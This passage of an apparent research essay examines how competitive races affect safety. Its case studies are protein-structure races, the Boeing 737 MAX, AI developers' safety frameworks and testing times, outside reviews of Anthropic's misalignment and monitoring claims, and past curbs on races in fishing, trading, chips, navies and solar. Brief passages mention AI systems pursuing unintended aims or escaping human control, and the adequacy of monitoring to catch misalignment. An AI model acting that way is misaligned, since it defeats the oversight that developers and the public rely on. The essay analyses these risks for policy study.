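Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes a date for each structure and a score for its fit to the experimental data. Each structure they studied was the first of its protein in the archive.

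To measure how promising a project looked, Hill and Stein predicted its citations from facts that scientists would have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of papers already written about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in how highly the papers ranked for citations, but scientists choosing a project have to guess too. Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited its own version of the structure by the time the winner's came out. They measured speed by the time between collecting X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the slow work of growing crystals. Their measure of quality combined scores for the sharpness of the data, the model's fit to some data set aside as a check, and the number of implausible bond angles.

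They then compared very promising proteins (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race, though only about one in ten of them was. Scientists finished the promising proteins' structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking to the edge of the bottom quarter.

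Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to solve. When they allowed for protein size, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only a tenth. About three quarters of it remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing glamorous proteins can't be the main cause.

Their best check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race because they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. If promising proteins were just harder to work on, these groups should do as badly on them as other labs do.

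| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | Other labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the last column to competition. They consider 0.39 conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also race a little. But it could be too high. Those groups tended to solve smaller proteins, and if they left the most awkward of the promising ones to others, difficulty would still explain some of the difference.

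A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The biologists expected to submit a paper after 11 months if they read that a rival was very likely, and after 17 months if they read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4% overall and 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments or running new ones. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, though fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. The evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them skip checks, perhaps partly because people don't like to admit skipping them.

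Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This was expensive, because improving a structure usually means starting a new experiment. In one example, a careful team needs a year, while a team that rushes finishes in six months, but then a second team needs a full year to reach the standard the first could have reached alone. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. Under other estimates of the cost per structure, the total could be as low as $1.5 billion or as high as $8.8 billion.

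*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that came second in these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though their work got less attention. Scientists rush even though they lose little by coming second, which suggests that AI developers might rush even if several of them expect to survive. But an AI developer can't take back a release that has already caused a disaster, whereas biologists can replace a poor structure later.

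### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane to replace its 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and the next month Boeing's board approved the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737. This plane, the 737 MAX, entered service in May 2017, and by March 2019 two had crashed, killing 346 people.

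The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed competition most directly. Its September 2020 report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, said "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the new one, which gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice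 Department it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about MCAS.

The committee gave other causes. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, who had a conflict of interest. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there might be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but let the plane keep flying.

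Other official inquiries said less about competition or nothing at all. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including the single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and incomplete maintenance records, but not competition with Airbus. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete system, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and that treating the MAX as a completely new plane would not necessarily have made it safer.

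These differences arise partly because the inquiries set out to explain different things. Accident investigators concentrate on the chain of failures that led to a crash, while a congressional committee is more likely to ask why managers made the choices they did. There is good evidence that competition influenced those choices. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had less reason to choose the quicker design, and Southwest would have had less power to demand a plane that needed little training.

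Competition is a poorer explanation for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The plane already had two of these sensors, and Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it compare them. Using both from the start would probably have cost very little compared with the roughly $20 billion Boeing lost because of the crashes. Airbus was in the same race, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes in its first years of service. The case shows one way a race can contribute to a disaster, but one pair of companies can't show how often that happens.

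### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI developers have written down what they will do if a rival is less careful. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) explains that the main frameworks are voluntary promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and hold them back if the risks pass a threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the framework when it likes.

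In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic already had a similar provision in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It reasoned that it would add little to a serious danger that a competitor had already created. Google DeepMind's framework notes that some of its safeguards will do much less good unless the rest of the industry adopts them.

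This reasoning holds for some dangers but not others. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model with the same abilities. But if the danger is that AI systems escape human control, each company's systems add their own risk. If one reckless company creates a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, and four others then relax their safeguards because each would add only 0.5%, the four together double the risk.

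Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral 2023 commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure, and Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

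That argument could be right, but in Gan's model a lab that slowed down alone still lowered the risk, partly because its rivals also slowed down somewhat. Nobody knows whether real rivals would do the same.

Anthropic's other reasons were that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards required help from governments. It retained a promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A leader can delay most easily, which fits the models in which a firm with a secure lead slows down.

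Other companies have made similar changes. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols. These changes are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when they write safety policies. They are weaker evidence about safety itself, because a company can take precautions it never promised or break the promises it made.

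### Less time for testing

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks.

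Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but people outside the company could already use the model.

Shorter testing isn't always worse, since a company that automates its tests may run more of them in a week than it once ran in a month. However, automation helps much less with problems that testers find only by using a model for a long time, such as those in GPT-4 that took two months to appear. The newspaper's sources also couldn't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals. It might still have wanted to release quickly to start earning money sooner.

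### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August 2026, covering its models as of mid-July. It judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The February report had called that risk very low. *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

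The evaluation group METR published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Material that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

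If that is correct, low risk today does not mean that competition leaves enough room for safety. The models' limited ability provides a safety margin without any effort by developers, and the race is shrinking that margin. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

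METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI will automate research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's list of policy changes since February includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. Companies may have good technical reasons for moving a threshold, but outsiders will find it hard to rule out commercial ones while the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold.

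### Money that companies rarely disclose

The simplest test would be whether companies spend a smaller share of their resources on safety when competition gets tougher, but public accounts don't list safety spending separately. Alphabet, for example, reports a single figure for research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed the documents for a stock market listing, but accounting rules don't require even listed companies to disclose safety spending. The 5% of computing power that labs spend on safety research in Gan's model is an assumption.

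OpenAI made the best-known public promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged computing power would soon have been a small part of its total. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 is about 0.3% of what it has three years later.

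Safety spending is also hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do harm and easier to sell. A company could report a large figure by counting all of that work, or a tiny one by counting only research on catastrophic risks. Anyone comparing companies would need a common definition as well as the numbers.

### The case for a race to the top

Competition could also improve safety. According to a Korean news article, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. Business customers pay for reliable systems, but they have little reason to pay extra for protection against catastrophes.

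Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers, which markets discourage fairly well, from accidents that hurt other people. Trout adds that AI developers may do too little safety research because it is costly at the start and rivals can use the results. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careless company would also bear only part of that damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about who bears the harm does not depend on that.

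Boeing's experience suggests that markets may not prevent even the accidents that hurt customers. Airlines are expert buyers, and Boeing had strong reason to fear a crash. But the airlines could easily see the price of simulator training, while the weakness in MCAS was hidden from them. Customers of AI companies similarly notice within days if a model invents facts, but they can't easily tell how it would behave in a new situation.

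Anthropic's executives argue instead that if one developer gains customers or staff by adopting a good safety practice, the others will copy it. They call this a race to the top. There is some evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with one in May 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI turned on similar protections in July.

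But companies that adopt similar safeguards at about the same time may not be copying each other, just as companies that raise their budgets together may not be racing. The British government had asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. By mid-2025 several companies also had models that might help an amateur make a weapon, so each would have needed new protections whatever its rivals did. Companies can also copy weaker rules, and OpenAI's competitor clause came after Anthropic's.

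Safety work has grown. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, up from about 400 in 2022. Outside evaluation has grown too, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by September OpenAI was working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is a reason to doubt that rivalry crowds out all safety work, but it isn't really a race to the top, because the companies are cooperating.

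Developers have also sometimes accepted losses for the sake of safety. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, in August 2026. Security researchers had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework, and some business customers lost access during their work. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company around the time that Anthropic loosened its scaling policy. If these accounts are right, competition has not made safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, credits it with taking stands that hurt it and with having a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. A race to the top could produce this result because it encourages companies to be safer than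 their rivals, which may not be safe enough.

### Why the effect of racing is still unknown

The effects of racing are harder to study in AI than in science or fishing. Hill and Stein had quality scores for thousands of projects, and could compare scientists who were racing with a group who had little reason to. Researchers studying AI have only a handful of companies and no agreed measure of safety, and every frontier developer has rivals. They also can't compare safety before and after a race ended, as people could when quotas ended the race to catch fish.

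Competition among AI developers increased between 2023 and 2026, but models also became more capable, testing became more automated and US politics turned against regulation for a time. Any of these changes could affect how much testing a company does or what it promises. More capable models need more safety work, so safety teams could grow quickly and still fall behind. The public record is also uneven, because newspapers report canceled tests more often than tests that went as planned, and companies announce new safeguards more eagerly than weakened ones.

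Better data could reduce the uncertainty before the race ends. If developers published when they began and finished testing each model, how many hours the testing took, and what problems appeared after release, researchers could compare models from the same company. If a company regularly tested models less when a rival was about to launch, and those models later had more problems, that would be much stronger evidence than a change in policy. Researchers would still have to allow for differences between the models, since a company may hurry most with its best ones, which are also the hardest to test.

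## How five earlier races were curbed

Until 1995, fishing boats off Alaska caught most of a year's halibut in two or three days. The US government then changed the rules, and its records cover the fishery before and after. Stock traders, chip makers, navies and solar manufacturers have also run costly races that somebody tried to curb. Only some of these attempts worked, and even the best left part of the problem unsolved.

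### Halibut

Regulators set a total catch each year and closed the season when the fleet reached it. A skipper with a faster boat caught more before the closure, which left less for everyone else, so the fishery worked much like Tullock's contest. As owners bought more and faster boats, regulators had to close the season earlier and earlier. Kotlarov (2018), in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*, reports that the season lasted about 125 days in 1975, 25 days in 1980 and only two or three by the late 1980s.

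The rush wasted fish as well as money. Crews set more lines than they could haul in before the closure, and the abandoned lines kept killing halibut. Processors received most of a year's catch at once and had to freeze it, which lowered the price. Skippers also went out in bad weather, because missing an opening could cost them much of their income for the year.

In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual quotas. A quota is a fixed percentage of the year's total catch, and its owner can fish it at any time in the season or sell it, so a faster boat no longer brings its owner more fish. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski found in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that seasons grew to more than eight months. Knapp reported in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the share of halibut sold fresh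 more than doubled. Figures in the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) imply that lost gear killed 1.1 million pounds of halibut a year from 1992 to 1994 and 0.3 million a year from 1995 to 1999. The fleet landed just 7% less fish in the later period.

Halibut could be a lucky case, so *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared each of 39 US fisheries that had adopted quotas or similar rights with a matched fishery that had not. It found strong evidence that the new rules lengthened seasons. Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) mentions some exceptions among fisheries with several species, where crews sometimes hurried to catch the minor species so that they could take their time over the valuable ones.

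Quota owners who wanted to quit could also sell their quotas to those who wanted to stay, and so be paid to leave. By 2014 there were 73% fewer halibut boats and 44% fewer quota owners. The government had given out the quotas for free to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed fish between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their catch in their best five years from 1984 to 1990. Catches after 1990 didn't count, so nobody could get a bigger quota by fishing harder while officials worked out the details.

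This arrangement left other people worse off. Crew members and processors received no quota, and young fishermen now have to buy the quota that the first owners got free. Some small ports lost business as owners sold up or landed their fish in larger harbors. The council had wanted owners to keep fishing their own quotas, but by 2016 hired skippers were landing more than 37% of the halibut. Many of the boats that left also seem to have moved into other fisheries, which made those more crowded.

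### Fishing in bad weather

Quotas should also make fishing safer, because a crew that can wait for a calm day has less reason to go out in a storm. In the sablefish fishery off the US West Coast, the season had shrunk to about eight days before quotas extended it to seven months. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz found that fishing on the windiest days then fell by 79%, as the University of Washington (2016) reported. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that manages ocean fishing, reports that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87%. The 87% figure only compares the years before and after quotas, so it may partly reflect better equipment and training.

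In *A Safer Catch?*, Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022) extended the work to eight US fisheries. Crews generally took fewer risks with the weather once they had quotas, and the change was larger where the season had lengthened more. Atlantic scallop boats could already fish all year before they had quotas, and their trips on windy days fell by only about 24% relative to a comparison fleet.

Deaths are harder to interpret. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fleet, nobody died in the three years after quotas began, and death rates over the first six years were significantly lower than before. But deaths rose again in the mid-2000s, and the council's review found no clear trend from 1991 to 2015. Severe weather contributed to all four fatal vessel disasters after 2000, even though crews could by then choose when to fish over a season lasting months. Only 32 people died over the 25 years, so even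 a substantial improvement could be hard to detect. The Coast Guard also introduced new safety rules at about the same time as the quotas. It is fairly certain that the quotas reduced one kind of risk-taking, but much less certain how many lives they saved.

### Trading in millionths of a second

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news then makes it worth £10.02. Other traders see the news at almost the same moment. The firm tries to cancel its offer while they try to buy at the old price, and whoever reaches the exchange first gains the 2 pence. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Firms competing for these gains have paid for microwave links between cities, specialized hardware and space on the roofs of exchanges.

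Ordinary trading records show only the winners of races between high-frequency traders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the messages that traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those that arrived too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports a sample of 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. A typical large British stock had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Races made up 22% of the trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82% of them.

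Scaled up to the world's stock markets, the prize comes to about $5 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues did not observe how much the firms spend on speed, so this figure doesn't measure waste. The race resembles an all-pay auction, so in theory the firms could spend most of the prize if they are about equally fast, and considerably less if one or two are much faster than the rest.

Other investors pay for the races too, because a firm that expects to lose money on outdated offers charges everyone a little more. For every £1 million traded outside the races, investors pay a little over £300 to trade immediately, and the races account for about £53 of that. Ending the races would therefore cut the cost of trading immediately by about 17%.

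In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at one price. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than a rival would gain from that speed only if the news arrived in the last moments before an auction, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. The rest of the time, both would get their orders in and have to compete on price, so the firm in the example would sell its share for close to £10.02.

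A speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second, and some versions delay only the orders that would trade against an existing offer. The firm that made the offer then has time to cancel it.

Few exchanges have adopted either remedy fully. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second and handles a few percent of US stock trading. In 2020, US regulators rejected a longer, one-sided delay proposed by the exchange operator Cboe, partly because it would have treated some traders differently from others. Cboe's European exchange runs periodic auctions, but alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

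Exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed because they sell fast connections and data to the firms in it. An exchange that acted alone would also leave the race running elsewhere, since the United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other places to trade the same shares. In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying some orders but not others. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that fast traders who could avoid the delay made more money on Alpha, while trading became more expensive on other Canadian exchanges.

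### Joint research on chips

In the mid-1980s, American chip makers were falling behind Japanese competitors, and many were paying separately to solve the same manufacturing problems. Pooling the work would have saved money, but if a court found that doing so broke antitrust law, the companies could owe three times the damage they had caused.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk. Courts now had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, and a venture that notified the government in advance owed only actual damages if it lost an antitrust suit. In 1987, 14 leading chip makers founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the government contributed $100 million a year.

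Irwin and Klenow considered two ways the consortium might have affected its members' research spending. It might have raised spending by committing them to research they would otherwise have neglected because rivals could copy the results, or lowered it by letting them share work they would otherwise have duplicated. Comparing members with other American chip companies, they found that spending fell. An earlier version of the paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, put the reduction at around $300 million a year. It also pointed out that the subsidy would have been justified only if it led companies to do research they would otherwise have neglected, presumably because companies that save money by sharing research have reason enough to do it without a subsidy.

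The estimate is uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 study, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. The member companies were also not a random sample, so some might have cut their research anyway.

Even if the estimate is right, lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less waste. The members may have learned as much as before for less money, or they may have given up some research that would have helped other people.

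SEMATECH's members remained rivals, designing competing products and building their own factories. They cooperated to compete better abroad, not to end the race with Japan. A research alliance among the AI developers of one country might have the same purpose.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned fleets of larger battleships. They were competing for naval superiority, which depends on relative strength, so if every navy doubled in size, none would be stronger against the others. In 1921 Japan spent about a third of its government budget on its navy.

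The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the United States and Britain could each have 15 ships of the maximum size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no battleships for ten years. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, had opened the talks by offering to scrap 30 American ships, including 15 under construction, and asking Britain and Japan to give up 36 between them. The final treaty spared a few of these ships.

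A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the holiday to the end of 1936. The United States began no battleships between 1921 and 1937. Its naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to $333 million in 1923. The first treaty was only part of the reason for this drop, since the country was still demobilizing after the war and Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships.

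No inspectors enforced the treaty. But a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign observers could usually identify, so a country that broke the limit could expect its rivals to start building long before its own ship was ready. The same threat sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight a war near Japan.

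The navies soon began competing in cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies built up to these limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, and the race continued until the London treaty capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Some countries also cheated by building cruisers considerably heavier than they admitted, and an extra thousand tons or so was much easier to hide than an extra battleship.

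Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the lower limit. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The treaty had restrained Japan only while its leaders thought an unlimited race would be worse for Japan than the limits, and by 1934 they no longer thought so.

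### Solar panels in China

Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's solar panels. They competed for market share, and local governments that wanted jobs and tax revenue helped them with cheap land and loans. By 2024 the world's factories could make roughly twice as many panels as customers were installing. Prices fell by more than half in two years. Five of the largest Chinese manufacturers cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, nearly a third of their staff, and six of the largest lost a combined 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in the first half of 2025.

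This was clearly overinvestment by the industry's benchmark. It is less clearly so by society's, since people around the world got cheap solar power. Most of the panels were useful, unlike a battleship that its owner scraps or a trade that arrives a microsecond sooner.

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. In July 2025 the country's leaders called for an end to disorderly price-cutting and the closure of outdated factories. Ministries summoned the manufacturers to meetings, and the government tightened its rules against selling below cost. In December 2025, makers of polysilicon, the refined silicon used in solar panels, set up a company to buy excess factories and shut them down.

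The campaign raised polysilicon prices from about 35 yuan per kilogram in June 2025 to more than 50 by the autumn. Finished panel prices hardly moved, however, and the largest panel makers lost money again in 2025. The buyout company began with registered capital of 3 billion yuan, although manufacturers had earlier discussed a fund of about 50 billion. By early 2026, the campaign had permanently closed little of the industry.

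One problem is that when some manufacturers close, those that stay open get the higher price without giving anything up. Each company's local government also has a strong reason to help it stay open. Another problem is that an agreement to reduce output looks much like a cartel. In January 2026 China's market regulator warned polysilicon makers not to coordinate their prices, production or capacity, even though other parts of the government wanted them to stop undercutting each other.

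The government then announced a simpler measure, the end of a tax rebate on exported panels in April 2026. This makes surplus panels more expensive to sell abroad and doesn't require manufacturers to agree on anything. But the advance notice gave foreign customers a reason to order early, which could support the weakest factories for a few more months. Several panel makers have meanwhile expanded into batteries, another industry where Chinese officials worry about excess capacity.

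### Why some remedies lasted longer than others

The five races differed in many ways at once, so a comparison can suggest what helped but can't prove it.

| Race | Rivals | What the remedy limited | Who enforced it | What those who gave way received | Where rivalry continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halibut | Thousands of boats | Each owner's catch | US government | Free quotas they could sell | Other fisheries |
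| Trading | Six leading firms | The advantage of speed | Individual exchanges | Nothing | Other exchanges |
| Chip research | 14 members | Nothing directly | The members, with a public subsidy | Shared research results | Products, factories and Japan |
| Battleships | Five navies | Number and size of ships | The threat of a new race | Limits on Pacific bases, for Japan | Cruisers |
| Solar panels | Dozens of manufacturers | Low prices and excess factories | Chinese government | Planned buyouts | Batteries |

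The halibut fishery had by far the most rivals of the five races and also the most durable remedy, although restraint is often said to be easier among few rivals. The fishermen didn't need to trust each other because the government could punish anyone who overfished. The five navies had no authority above them, so their agreement lasted only while each preferred it to a race. Having few rivals probably matters most when they have to enforce the rules themselves.

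Curbs also worked better when they limited something easy to measure. Officials can weigh halibut at the dock, and a foreign navy could count battleships. Solar capacity and prices are harder to track, because a closed factory can reopen and a company can disguise a price cut as a rebate or better payment terms. But a rule that limits only what is easy to count encourages rivals to compete in something else, as the navies did with cruisers.

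Fishing shows this best, because regulators tried several remedies in the same industry. Before they adopted quotas, many of them limited boat length, engine power, the amount of gear or crew size. As Pfeiffer and colleagues explain, owners responded by spending more on whatever the rules didn't limit. The limits didn't change the reward for catching a fish before somebody else did. Quotas removed most of that reward, so regulators no longer had to anticipate every new way of catching fish faster.

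Batch auctions would do the same for trading, since being slightly faster would almost never be profitable. SEMATECH made it less valuable to be first to solve the problems its members worked on together, because the others would get the answer too. The Washington treaty and the Chinese campaign mainly capped effort. Naval superiority was worth as much after 1922 as before, and a solar manufacturer that takes customers from a rival still keeps them.

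Reducing the reward is the better approach where it is possible, but it requires someone who controls the prize. The US government could divide up the right to catch halibut, and an exchange can set the rules for its own trades. Nobody could divide up naval superiority, and no single authority controls the worldwide market for AI. Control also isn't enough if whoever has it profits from the race, as the exchanges do.

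Compensation made it easier for rivals to accept a remedy. Halibut boat owners who left could sell their quotas for substantial sums, and those who stayed could afford to buy them because the fishery had become more profitable. The Chinese buyout plan also relies on compensation, but a polysilicon maker that refuses to contribute still benefits from the closures, whereas a halibut boat owner had to buy a departing rival's quota to benefit. Generous compensation can also shift the unfairness to people outside the deal, such as the fishing crews who received nothing.

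### Races that nobody curbed

Races end less often than these five cases suggest. Four of them are well known because somebody passed a law, signed a treaty or founded an organization, and historians rarely write about an agreement that never happened. For example, in 1912 and 1913 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year. The ships were as easy to count as they were in 1922, and there were fewer rivals. Germany was not interested, and both countries kept building until the war.

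The difference in 1922 was that the main rivals had just fought an expensive war as allies and wanted to save money. The treaty was well designed, but it might have failed with different governments or a few years earlier. Anyone who studied only the 1922 treaty would give its design too much credit.

Remedies also tend to arrive when a race is at its worst, when things might improve somewhat anyway. Chinese solar manufacturers would probably have closed some factories after two years of heavy losses even if the government had done nothing. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after the government's campaign would credit it with those closures.

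The study of 39 fisheries best avoids both errors, because Birkenbach and colleagues didn't select only the successes and compared each fishery with one that had kept its old rules. Its results are still limited to fisheries where regulators chose to introduce quotas, perhaps because they expected quotas to work there. No comparable study exists for arms races or industrial investment, where there are far fewer cases and hardly any good comparison groups.

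## What could restrain frontier AI developers now

A restraint on AI developers can shrink the reward for being first, make speed more expensive, or limit speed directly. These approaches can slow a race equally but leave the firms with very different profits. In the earlier Tullock contest, four firms compete for a prize of 400, spend 300 in total, and each expect a profit of 25. The table compares three ways of halving the resources they use.

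| Restraint | Resources used in the race | Each firm's expected profit | Paid to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 25 | 0 |
| The winner gives away half the prize | 150 | 12.5 | 200 |
| Speed costs twice as much | 150 | 25 | 150 |
| Each firm may spend at most 37.5 | 150 | 62.5 | 0 |

If the price of speed doubles, each firm still spends 75 but buys half as much speed, so its profit doesn't change. The extra 150 goes to whoever raised the price, such as a lender, a chip maker or a government. A cap on speed more than doubles each firm's profit, because every firm spends less and has the same chance of winning. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to prefer agreed limits on speed, whether or not they think AI is dangerous.

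None of the three restraints makes a firm account for the harm it might do to others, so firms could still be careless even if the race slowed.

### Lenders and shareholders

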